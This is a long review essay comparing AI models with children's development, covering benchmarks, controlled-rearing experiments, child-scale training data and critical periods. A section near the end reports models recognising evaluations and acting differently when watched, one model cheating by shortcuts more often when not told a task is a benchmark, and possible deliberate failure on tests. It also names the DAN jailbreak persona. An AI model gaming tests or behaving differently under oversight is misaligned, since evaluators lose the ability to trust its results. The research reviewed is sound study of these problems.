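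Children's typical errors can help explain a model's errors. A child who thinks that pouring water into another glass changes its amount usually says that the taller glass has more. Two models may get the same low score on this task for different reasons. One that consistently chooses the taller glass may be judging by height, while one that chooses at random may not have understood the question.

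The ability scale can also show when a single score is misleading. It works like a Guttman scale that allows for luck, since a subject three units above a question's difficulty should get it right about 95 per cent of the time. If a model fails many questions that far below its estimated level, the estimate doesn't describe the model, and the researcher should report results for each kind of question separately. The researcher also has to say which children the scale comes from. The LEVANTE project advises against comparing children across countries, because the Colombian children took the tests at school, the Canadians in a laboratory and the Germans at home.

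Children's norms would be most useful for following one model through training. DEVBENCH, the earlier benchmark that compared models with toddlers' looking, also had results from older children and adults on seven language tasks. It tested checkpoints of OpenCLIP and found that the model's answers became more like adults' as training went on. Tan and colleagues could not repeat this with LEVANTE-bench because they knew of no major family of image-and-text models with public checkpoints. They also had no model that had learned from the sights and speech of a child's own life and could answer their questions, so they could not tell how much of the difference between models and children comes from training data.

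## Changing what a model learns from and measuring the effect

Even if a model's scores rise over its checkpoints in the same order as children's scores rise with age, the model and the children might have improved for different reasons, since most abilities improve with training or age. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that matching learning curves are only a correlation and do not establish that models and children change through the same mechanism. They would be more convinced if researchers altered the training data, its order or the network's design, and development changed as a theory predicts.

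Some psychologists think that children learn about beliefs partly by hearing people talk about what others think. If language models learn this way too, removing such talk from their training text should delay or prevent that learning. Nobody could ethically do this to a child, but researchers have long done similar experiments with animals. In controlled rearing, they control what an animal experiences from birth to find out which experiences an ability requires.

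### Chicks raised in an artificial world

Chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care, as *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains. They also become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it, so researchers can test whether the chicks know where it is.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised them with a single virtual object. Nothing hid the object during the first four days. In the tests, it moved behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more time near that screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen.

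A second experiment gave half of its eight chicks misleading evidence. For four chicks, the object always came out from behind the screen it had gone behind. For the other four, it always came out from behind the other screen. Both patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events. But in the tests, all eight spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared.

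Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and withstands contrary evidence. The second experiment could be explained more simply by chicks going to the last place they saw the object. The moving screen in the first experiment partly controls for this, because the chicks last saw the object in the middle. Experience also matters in some cases, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place do worse on tests of object permanence.

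### Doing the same with models

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained neural networks on a simulation of what chicks had seen in an earlier experiment. The chicks had spent a week with one object that turned through 60 degrees, and could then recognise it from 11 new ranges of viewpoints. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick, equivalent to a little over two hours of video. They trained each network three times from different random seeds.

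The networks recognised the object at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest network did worse than the others. However, the test favoured the networks, because Pandey and colleagues read out their answers with a classifier trained on labelled pictures of two objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range.

That study held the experience constant and changed the learner. To find out which experience matters, researchers do the reverse:

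1. Choose an experience that a theory says the ability needs.
2. Prepare two sets of training data that differ only in that experience and contain the same amount of material.
3. Train models of the same design on each set, using several random seeds.
4. Give all the models the same test, along with other tests that the change should not affect.
5. Check whether the two groups differ by more than models within a group do.

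*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) shows why the models being compared need equal amounts of training data. The study used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings of young children. For each of ten children, it trained some models on transcripts with the child's own speech removed and others on transcripts with the same amount of randomly chosen speech removed. Removing the child's speech made new text harder to predict (9.76 bits per word, against 9.50), and the difference was in the same direction for all ten children. If the choice of speech made no difference, the probability of all ten results pointing in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024. A comparison with models trained on the complete transcripts could not have separated the effect of losing the child's speech from the effect of having less text.

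Grammar scores on BLiMP hardly differed between the groups, but they were only about 52 per cent, and guessing gives 50 per cent, so they had little room to fall.

Removing examples from the training data can also show what a model can work out without them. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes models that never saw phrases such as "a beautiful five days" in training. They still handled new examples of this construction well above chance if they had seen related phrases such as "a few days", but models trained on scrambled versions of the construction did not.

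### Training on what children see

SAYCam is a collection of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads for about two hours a week, between the ages of 6 and 32 months. In December 2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reported what happened when Ellen Su, Solim LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on its 472 hours. They tested this model and three others on IntPhys 2, the harder set of possible and impossible events:

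| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam (472 hours) | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online instructional videos (128 hours) | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mixed collection (over 1.73 million hours) | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for current models to learn intuitive physics.

All four models scored close to chance, so the results show little about the effect of children's video. The older IntPhys videos would have been more informative, since V-JEPA did fairly well on them after training on the same 128 hours of instructional video. The small V-JEPA model used to study where surprise occurs, which was trained on BabyView, scored only slightly above chance on those videos. The models in the table also differ in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training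 data.

A different learning method did much better with children's video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained the network BabyZWM on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children. The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and must predict the rest of the later frame. This requires taking the appearance of objects from the first frame and working out their movement from the few visible patches of the later one.

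The researchers tested BabyZWM on short films of a hand moving objects, such as pulling away something that supports another object. BabyZWM and the standard V-JEPA 2 were both nearly perfect in most categories. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView was not, even though BabyZWM learned from the same video, so the result depended on the learning method. A BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of video from a single child performed about as well on most tasks as the one trained on video from all the children.

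This weakens the case that vision alone is insufficient, but does not overturn it. The test showed BabyZWM where the hand would end up, and its films had no hidden objects, which a network that sees only two frames could not track. Aw and colleagues have not shown that BabyZWM could pass IntPhys 2.

Neither collection contains everything a child learns from. A child who drops a cup feels its weight and decides to let go, but the camera records only the fall. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating their own movements to what they see. BabyView includes motion sensor data, which could help test this, but neither collection includes data on touch.

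The recordings also cover only part of what children see. Wang, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM*, note that the SAYCam families often recorded at the same times each week, which limited the variety of scenes. To make up for this, the researchers added internet pictures that resembled SAYCam and had GPT-4o rewrite the captions as an adult might speak to a two-year-old. Models trained on this mixture did better than models trained on SAYCam plus the same number of random pictures with captions, especially at matching pictures to short phrases. But the researchers changed both the pictures and the wording, so the comparison does not show which helped. The test pictures also came from SAYCam, which favored training pictures chosen to resemble it.

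### Training on as much text as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. By comparison, a five-year-old in a talkative home may have heard more than 50 million words. The training text includes transcripts of adults talking to children. Ordinary tests use words that these models have never seen, so the organisers removed questions containing such words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) acknowledges that the remaining questions differ from the training text in sentence length and style.

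*BabyReasoningBench* tests reasoning in these models. Its developer, Kaustubh Dhole, compared one model trained on 10 million words with another trained on 100 million. These are the scores on the four false-belief tasks and some of the other 15 tasks:

| Task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: Sally and Anne | 64% | 64% |
| False belief: object moved | 36% | 64% |
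| False belief: mixed stories | 64% | 82% |
| False belief: expected or unexpected action | 82% | 91% |
| Causes come before effects | 64% | 100% |
| Solving a problem by analogy | 0% | 36% |
| Transitive inference | 9% | 36% |
| Number unchanged by an accident | 100% | 55% |
| Working out which things cause which | 82% | 18% |
| Reasoning from pretend facts | 64% | 9% |

The two models averaged 52 and 54 per cent over all 19 tasks. The model trained on ten times as much text did better on ten tasks, worse on seven and the same on two.

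Each task has only 11 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 9 points. Overall, the second model answered 112 of the 209 questions correctly, and the first answered 109. The questions within a task are variations on a single original, which GPT-5.2 wrote. A model biased towards one kind of wording could get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, which may explain scores such as 0 and 100 per cent. The false-belief scores are also hard to interpret without separate scores for matching true-belief stories.

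The comparison also includes only one model for each amount of text, so it cannot separate the effect of more text from differences between training runs. It provides little evidence about whether 100 million words are enough for a model to attribute beliefs.

Small models may also fail to learn things that larger ones learn from the same kind of experience. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on 100 million words learned some of the grammar of "let alone", as in "I can't walk, let alone run". On a test of its meaning, they were right 4.9 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 94 per cent when asked directly. A similar experiment on belief attribution could therefore find no effect simply because none of its models had learned to attribute beliefs in the first place.

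### Whether models have a critical period

Researchers can also keep the training data the same and change its order. People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well than those who start early. Children can forget their first language if they stop hearing it, but adults rarely do. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, mention Korean children adopted in France who no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

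Some theories attribute this critical period to an inborn change in the developing brain. Others hold that learning itself makes a network harder to change. If every successful learner becomes less flexible in this way, language models should too.

Constantinescu and colleagues trained two kinds of small language model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on six passes through 600 million tokens each of English and either German or Finnish. They mainly compared models that learned both languages together with models that learned English only after finishing the other language. Learning both together should lead to better English in people, but in the models it led to English that was slightly worse or about the same. Eight times as much training did not produce a critical period either.

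When the models learned English first instead, they forgot most of it while learning the second language. Continuing to train them on English prevented this, but adult emigrants usually remember their first language without such practice.

The researchers then made some models less flexible after they had learned the first language, by changing what training tries to minimise:

total penalty = prediction error in the second language + *λ* × cost of changing parameters that matter for the first

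When *λ* is 0, the model can change freely. When *λ* is high, it retains the first language but hardly learns the second. At intermediate values, the models showed both human effects to some degree, retaining part of the first language and learning the second less well. This shows that a loss of flexibility could produce both effects, but the researchers built that loss into the models, so the result is not evidence that the same thing happens in children.

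The main result counts against the claim that successful learning inevitably produces a critical period, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. The result is only weak evidence that the human critical period is inborn, since brains might lose flexibility through experience even if these models do not. The models also began the second language with a new optimizer (the program that adjusts the parameters), which may have made them more flexible than uninterrupted training would have.

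Another possible problem is that the late learners had seen some English early. *Dango* (2026) points out that text collected in other languages often contains stray English, and that this may have affected earlier studies, including this one.

Earlier experiments with much smaller networks found that early learning made later learning harder. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that their models had enough spare capacity to avoid this. If so, the effect of an experience can depend on a model's size, and their result may not hold for far larger models.

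### An experiment on belief attribution

A similar experiment could test whether models need stories about false beliefs to learn to attribute false beliefs to others. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) discusses a related proposal by Michael Frank to train models with and without words such as "know" and "believe". Studies of children have linked hearing such words to understanding other minds. But a story can show that someone is mistaken without these words, and many sentences that use them aren't about mistakes. Removing the stories would test more directly whether a model learns from examples of people acting on false beliefs.

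The experiment could run as follows:

1. Use a classifier to find passages in which someone acts on a belief that the text shows to be wrong, and check a sample by hand.
2. Make one training set without these passages, and another without the same amount of text of similar length, source and subject.
3. Train at least three models on each set with different random seeds, and save checkpoints often.
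4. Test every checkpoint on the 192 stories about moved objects, using both endings because of the learned association with "thinks".
5. Also test grammar, memory for where the objects were, and the matching stories about outdated photographs.

The belief score would be the difference between false-belief and true-belief stories calculated earlier for OLMo 2. If models trained without random passages averaged 40 points and models trained without false-belief passages averaged 10, the effect of the removal would be 30 points. The other tests would help to explain it:

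| Result of removing the passages | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the belief score falls | The ability depends on examples of false beliefs |
| Belief and photograph scores fall | The passages teach models to track outdated information in general |
| Grammar and memory also fall | The removal damaged the models more generally |
| Only the belief score with "thinks" falls | The passages mainly teach an association with the verb |
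| No score falls | Other text is enough, or too many of the passages remained |

The last possibility would be hard to rule out because false beliefs are common in fiction, jokes and news about fraud. If the training text contained ten million such passages and the classifier found 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would remain. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a simpler case of this difficulty. In the models with the most training, removing examples of four grammatical patterns lowered accuracy to chance or below on three of them. The researchers suspect that their filters missed some examples of the fourth.

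One solution is to train further models after removing 50, 90 and 99 per cent of the passages the classifier finds. If the belief score falls steadily as more passages are removed, the remaining ones probably still matter. Researchers could also remove only stories about moved objects. If that lowered the score as much as removing passages about every kind of false belief, the models would seem to have learned a familiar plot more than a general ability.

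The experiment would need models of about 7 billion parameters or more, like the OLMo 2 models whose false-belief scores improved. Rivière and colleagues note that those models had by then trained on orders of magnitude more language than a person encounters in a lifetime. Models as small as those in the BabyLM Challenge would probably fail false-belief tests whichever text they learned from. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text restricted by school level, so controlled training is possible at nearly the necessary scale.

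A version that uses less compute could start from a public OLMo 2 checkpoint saved before the scores improved and continue training with and without the passages. Since that checkpoint would already have been trained on many stories about false beliefs, this version could test only whether more of them are needed for the scores to improve.

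## Where the comparison with children breaks down

Better test questions cannot remove every difference between a model and a child, even if the model learns from carefully chosen text. The model's training text may describe similar experiments, and the model may detect that it is being tested. It has no body, and it is often unclear whether the test subject is the network, one conversation or the character that the network plays. These differences rule out only some conclusions about models.

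### Models have read how people behave

In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical questionnaire about anxiety. Its score suggested little or no anxiety at first, but high anxiety after it read about a traumatic event such as a military ambush. The score fell partway back after GPT-4 read a relaxation text. The stories may have put GPT-4 into a state that resembles anxiety. But its training text included clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts, so it may just have given the answers that usually follow such a story.

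A model may pass a test because it has read how people generally respond in that situation, which Schulz and Scheuber call extrapolation from the training text. This is harder to rule out than memorised test items, because rewording the questions doesn't help. Researchers who study infants or rats don't face this problem, because their subjects haven't read anything.

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three routes by which a researcher can change how a model responds:

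| Route | What changes the model's responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Text that names, describes or shows the state | A story about an ambush before an anxiety questionnaire |
| Consequences | The outcomes of the model's own actions | Rewards that do not depend on what the model does |
| Perturbation | A direct change to the parameters or activations | Adding the "think vector" during a false-belief story |

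People who learn the same thing in different ways can respond alike in one test and differently in another. Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face in three ways. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could consciously see it. When it appeared too briefly for that, only the people who had received a shock or watched someone else receive one reacted.

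### Forecasting a result from the text

To test for extrapolation, Schulz and Scheuber ask whether other language models can predict the result from the same text:

1. Choose at least two models from developers other than the subject's, including one that finished training before the study appeared, if possible.
2. Show them the text that the subject will read and tell them what the experiment measures.
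3. Ask them to predict the result for a person who has read the text and for a model that has read it, using several wordings.
4. Run the experiment repeatedly to find out how much the scores vary by chance.
5. Compare the forecasts with the results, using a margin set in advance.

The forecasts have to come from other developers' models because a copy of the subject shares its parameters. If a copy predicted the result correctly, it might just be giving the subject's own answer in a different form.

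Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall in anxiety scores for a person reading the texts. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. The forecasts do not show that GPT-4 lacked such a state, since a model that had one might give the same answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell more after the relaxation texts than any model had forecast. They see this as a reason to study that model's internal workings, not as evidence of anxiety.

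The forecasts would be more useful for checking claims that a model makes the same mistakes as children than for many tests of ability. Any good reader can predict the correct answer to a false-belief story, so a successful forecast could not distinguish understanding from extrapolation. If a model answers that a taller glass holds more water, it may be repeating textbook descriptions of Piaget's experiments. A better test would use a new task and record the model's answers before anyone had published children's results.

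Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in one. Most compared the machine with an identical copy without the same history. But no study of a machine trained on text ran a test that ruled out extrapolation. None measured a forecast or used a "told copy", which reads a description of the training instead of going through it. In 12 studies, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

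The audit does not show that all the other results came from extrapolation. This explanation did not apply to nine of the induced states, because the agents had never trained on text or the input was the same in every condition. The audit covered psychiatric studies, not developmental ones, but the classic tests of children are just as widely described in print. A comparison with an identical copy can still show that a story or a course of training changed a model's answers, but not that the change came from a process that people share.

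### Models can recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on a different set of transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

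*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test when asked about it may not have done so while taking it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the activations of six open models. They compared prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" with prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, and used the difference in activations to classify other prompts. At the best layer, this separated test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, although the two may also differ in style. In their answers, the models showed signs of recognising a test at most 6.1 per cent of the time.

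A model's recognition that it is being tested can also increase during training, which makes developmental trajectories harder to interpret. The signal that Heidari and colleagues found was already present in pretrained OLMo 3 models and became clearer after the first stage of post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with signs of recognition rose from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. Li and colleagues cite a much larger rise that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20 to 80 per cent over training. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs include statements that it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models' outputs did.

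It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that and controlling it are separate abilities. It also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

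One recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, did respond strongly when told that a task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. In a quick experiment that *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls tentative, the model cheated by taking a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts without a line saying this and 7 per cent with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53 per cent of attempts with it and 57 per cent without it.

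A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it believes the test is for than on whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the agents they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their success rates substantially. A false description had the opposite effect to a true one. The same may be true of children when an adult repeats Piaget's question about the two rows of counters.

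Developers have begun to report how often a model's awareness of being tested seems to affect what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge concluded from the model's internal states that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

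A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so researchers cannot assume it would be as honest or careful in ordinary use as it is in a test. A correct solution to a hard problem is still good evidence of ability, even if the model recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have done badly on purpose. Comparing two versions of a story is fairly safe if both look equally like tests, as the true-belief and false-belief stories do.

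A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring test recognition at every checkpoint and comparing test results with the model's decisions in real use. With open models, they can also try to suppress the recognition. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

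### What counts as the subject

A child who takes two tests on different days is the same subject both times, and may remember the first test during the second. With a language model, the subject could be the network's parameters, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. It could also be a single conversation, whose text affects every later answer in it, or the assistant character that post-training has taught the network to play.

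Schulz and Scheuber suggest starting a new conversation to separate some of these possibilities. An effect that disappears depended on the text of the old conversation, while one that remains is in the parameters. The researcher also has to remove any memory file that the system reads at the start of each conversation, because it could bring the old text back.

Testing a model in a new conversation does not show whether the effect belongs to a character. Schulz and Scheuber cite a reasoning model that was rewarded for giving incorrect advice. After this training, its reasoning more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona people have used to get models to ignore their safety rules. The rewards may have strengthened a character the model had already learned from text. To check this, researchers can ask a copy of the model without the training to play the character. If the copy behaves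 the same way, the character may explain the result.

Even the assistant character may know little about the network that produces it. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments in which leading models could name their family, such as Claude, but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their general capability. A model's description of itself is therefore a poor guide to which system a researcher is testing.

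Post-training can also change a model much faster than a child develops. Heidari and colleagues identified the direction in OLMo 3's activations that distinguished tests from real use, and compared it across stages of training. The similarity between the directions in the pretrained model and the first post-trained version was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one, where 1 means identical. The directions in the later versions had a similarity of at least 0.998 to one another. Most of the change therefore came in the first stage of post-training, when the model learned from examples of how to respond.

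Post-training has no counterpart in childhood. If a model starts giving more mature answers after it, the model's abilities may have grown, or it may have learned to play a more mature character. Researchers can still draw conclusions about a specific checkpoint and prompt, and repeat the test with other prompts and characters to see how far the result extends. But plotting pretrained and post-trained checkpoints on one curve makes two different kinds of learning look like a single course of development.

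### Bodies, motives and amounts of experience

A child's memory, attention and control of movement improve as the brain and body mature, but most networks keep the same design and number of parameters throughout training. Children and models may therefore acquire two abilities in the same order for different reasons. A three-year-old may fail the Maxi task because the child cannot yet resist pointing to the chocolate, whereas an early checkpoint may fail because it has not learned enough from text to follow the story.

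Children also need far less language. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on at least 225 billion words (at about three-quarters of a word per token) before its false-belief score rose above chance. That is nearly 4,000 times as many words as a five-year-old in a talkative home may have heard, and many children pass the task before that age.

This comparison leaves out most of a child's experience. A child sees, touches and moves things, and gets help from other people. Shah and colleagues contrast this interactive, social learning with predicting the next token in a fixed collection of text. Infants also have their own motives, such as hunger and boredom, and they partly choose what to learn from by turning towards some things and reaching for others. During pretraining, a language model receives whatever text its developers supply, whether or not it would be useful at that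 point.

A model's success can show that a particular ability does not require a body. For example, if a text-only model passes well-controlled tests of belief attribution, then some learner can acquire what those tests measure from text alone. This does not show that children learn the same way, or that they could learn from words alone. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the right experience, enough capacity or the right learning method.

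Training a model on amounts of speech and video similar to what a child hears and sees narrows the difference between their experiences, and controlled-rearing studies can show which parts of that experience matter. Agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds also have some control over what they experience. None of these methods yet reproduces the combination of a child's body, family and years of activity.

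### Spontaneous looking and trained prediction

Infants look at things without being trained to, and an infant shown an impossible event can look at it, look away or fall asleep. A longer look may reflect interest in the event as well as surprise. A video model's prediction error, by contrast, is the quantity that training reduced, or one closely related to it, so a low error on possible events shows that the model has learned its training task.

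V-JEPA's prediction error causes no further action during the test, so the model can predict an impossible event badly without wanting to know what happened. It also cannot habituate to a repeated event as infants do, because its parameters stay fixed and it processes only a few seconds of video at a time. A model with a longer context might predict a repeated event better, but this would not show that it had lost interest.

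Researchers often use a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to it, to predict how long people take to read it. Shah and colleagues report that surprisal values differ substantially between models and that larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better. Values from a network's intermediate layers sometimes match people better than those from its final layer. A close match may therefore depend on which model and layer the researcher chose.

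Researchers can still use prediction error to test whether a model distinguishes matched possible and impossible events, but not to measure its interest in them. To measure something closer to interest, they could let an agent control a camera, show it both kinds of event and record which kind it inspects. The agent should not have been rewarded in training for inspecting strange events, because its choices would then reflect what it had learned to do for a reward.

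### What researchers can do with models but not infants

The biggest advantage of models is that researchers can copy them exactly. In an infant study, the children in the control group differ from the others in temperament, experience and how tired they are, so the researcher needs enough children for these differences to average out. With a model, one copy can go through an experience while an identical copy does not, as in the experiment with 16 pairs that Schulz and Scheuber describe. Researchers must still run both copies repeatedly, because a model's output is usually partly random.

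Researchers can also give one model far more tests than a child would sit through. An infant may complete only a few trials before starting to cry, but a model can read each of the 192 false-belief stories in a new conversation, in every wording the researcher wants to test. The researcher can then examine the pattern in one subject's answers instead of combining answers from many children, although the results still describe only one learner.

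Researchers can also keep a complete record of what a model learned from. SAYCam's head cameras missed most of each child's week, but a researcher can search every document that a fully open model trained on. However, most companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models.

Access to a model's internals can help researchers choose between theories that predict the same behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber give an example from research on rats. Animals that have been given shocks they cannot stop often fail to escape later shocks that they could stop. One theory is that they have learned that their actions make no difference. Another is that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals learn to overcome it when they have control.

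Decades of behavioural experiments did not settle whether passivity is the default. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats stopped shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but the next day they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control over the shocks. This supported the theory that passivity is the default.

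Researchers can switch off part of an open model, test it and switch that part back on, which nobody could do with a child. The result would show which computation that model needs. Only studies of children could show whether they use the same computation.

### Gopnik's objection and a reply

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that language models and children are different kinds of system. In a 2026 talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she rejected comparing AI to a golem, a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply the vegetables and chicken. In her view, the ingredients of a language model are the writings and labour of millions of people. She calls it a cultural technology, like writing,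 printing or a library, rather than a mind. Her essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Humanist Review, 2026) uses both stories and adds a third about a digital child.

Gopnik also distinguishes imitation (learning what others already know) from innovation (finding out something new). She says four-year-olds are very good at thinking of new things and large models are "terrible" at it. Children explore the world and update their beliefs based on what they find, whereas models mainly detect and recombine patterns in what people have produced. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), which she co-wrote, reports that children and adults take account of controllability and variability when they intervene to learn about causes.

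If she is right, a childlike answer from a model may show only that its training text contained such answers. Calling the model a young mind that will grow up as children do would be misleading. Her view also counts against giving a model a single mental age, because she argues in UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* that there is no single, all-purpose intelligence.

The best reply is that a model does not have to be like a child to help explain one. Shah and colleagues argue that models can help identify which computational principles are sufficient, and perhaps necessary, to produce patterns of human behaviour. If a system that never explores the physical world acquires an ability, physical exploration is not essential to that ability. Psychologists already learn from chicks and rats, which also differ greatly from children. Not every resemblance is informative, because a model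 may use a different method or need thousands of times as much language as a child. But researchers still have a reason to test models even if Gopnik is right about what they are.

Her description also fits some current models less well than earlier ones. Developers now train language-model agents with rewards over many steps, so the agents learn partly from the results of their actions, not just from what people wrote. Gopnik said that a system would be more like a two-year-old if it could explore the external world by itself and change its beliefs as a result. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and tries another method does part of this. But the agent will start the next conversation without what it learned unless the system saves that information or trains on it.

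There is some evidence that current models do not always make good use of exploration. Variengien gave models free access to the web and programming tools so they could test their own abilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended. These were quick experiments about self-knowledge, so they show little about exploration in general.

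A better test of Gopnik's claim would give children and agents an unfamiliar machine that breaks a familiar rule. For instance, it might turn on only when two objects are used together, whereas most machines in stories need just one switch. Each subject could experiment freely and then predict what new combinations would do. Giving another agent a record of the same trials would show whether choosing them helped. If the exploring agent learned the unusual rule and still used it in a later session, it would have done much of what Gopnik asks for, at least in a small artificial world.
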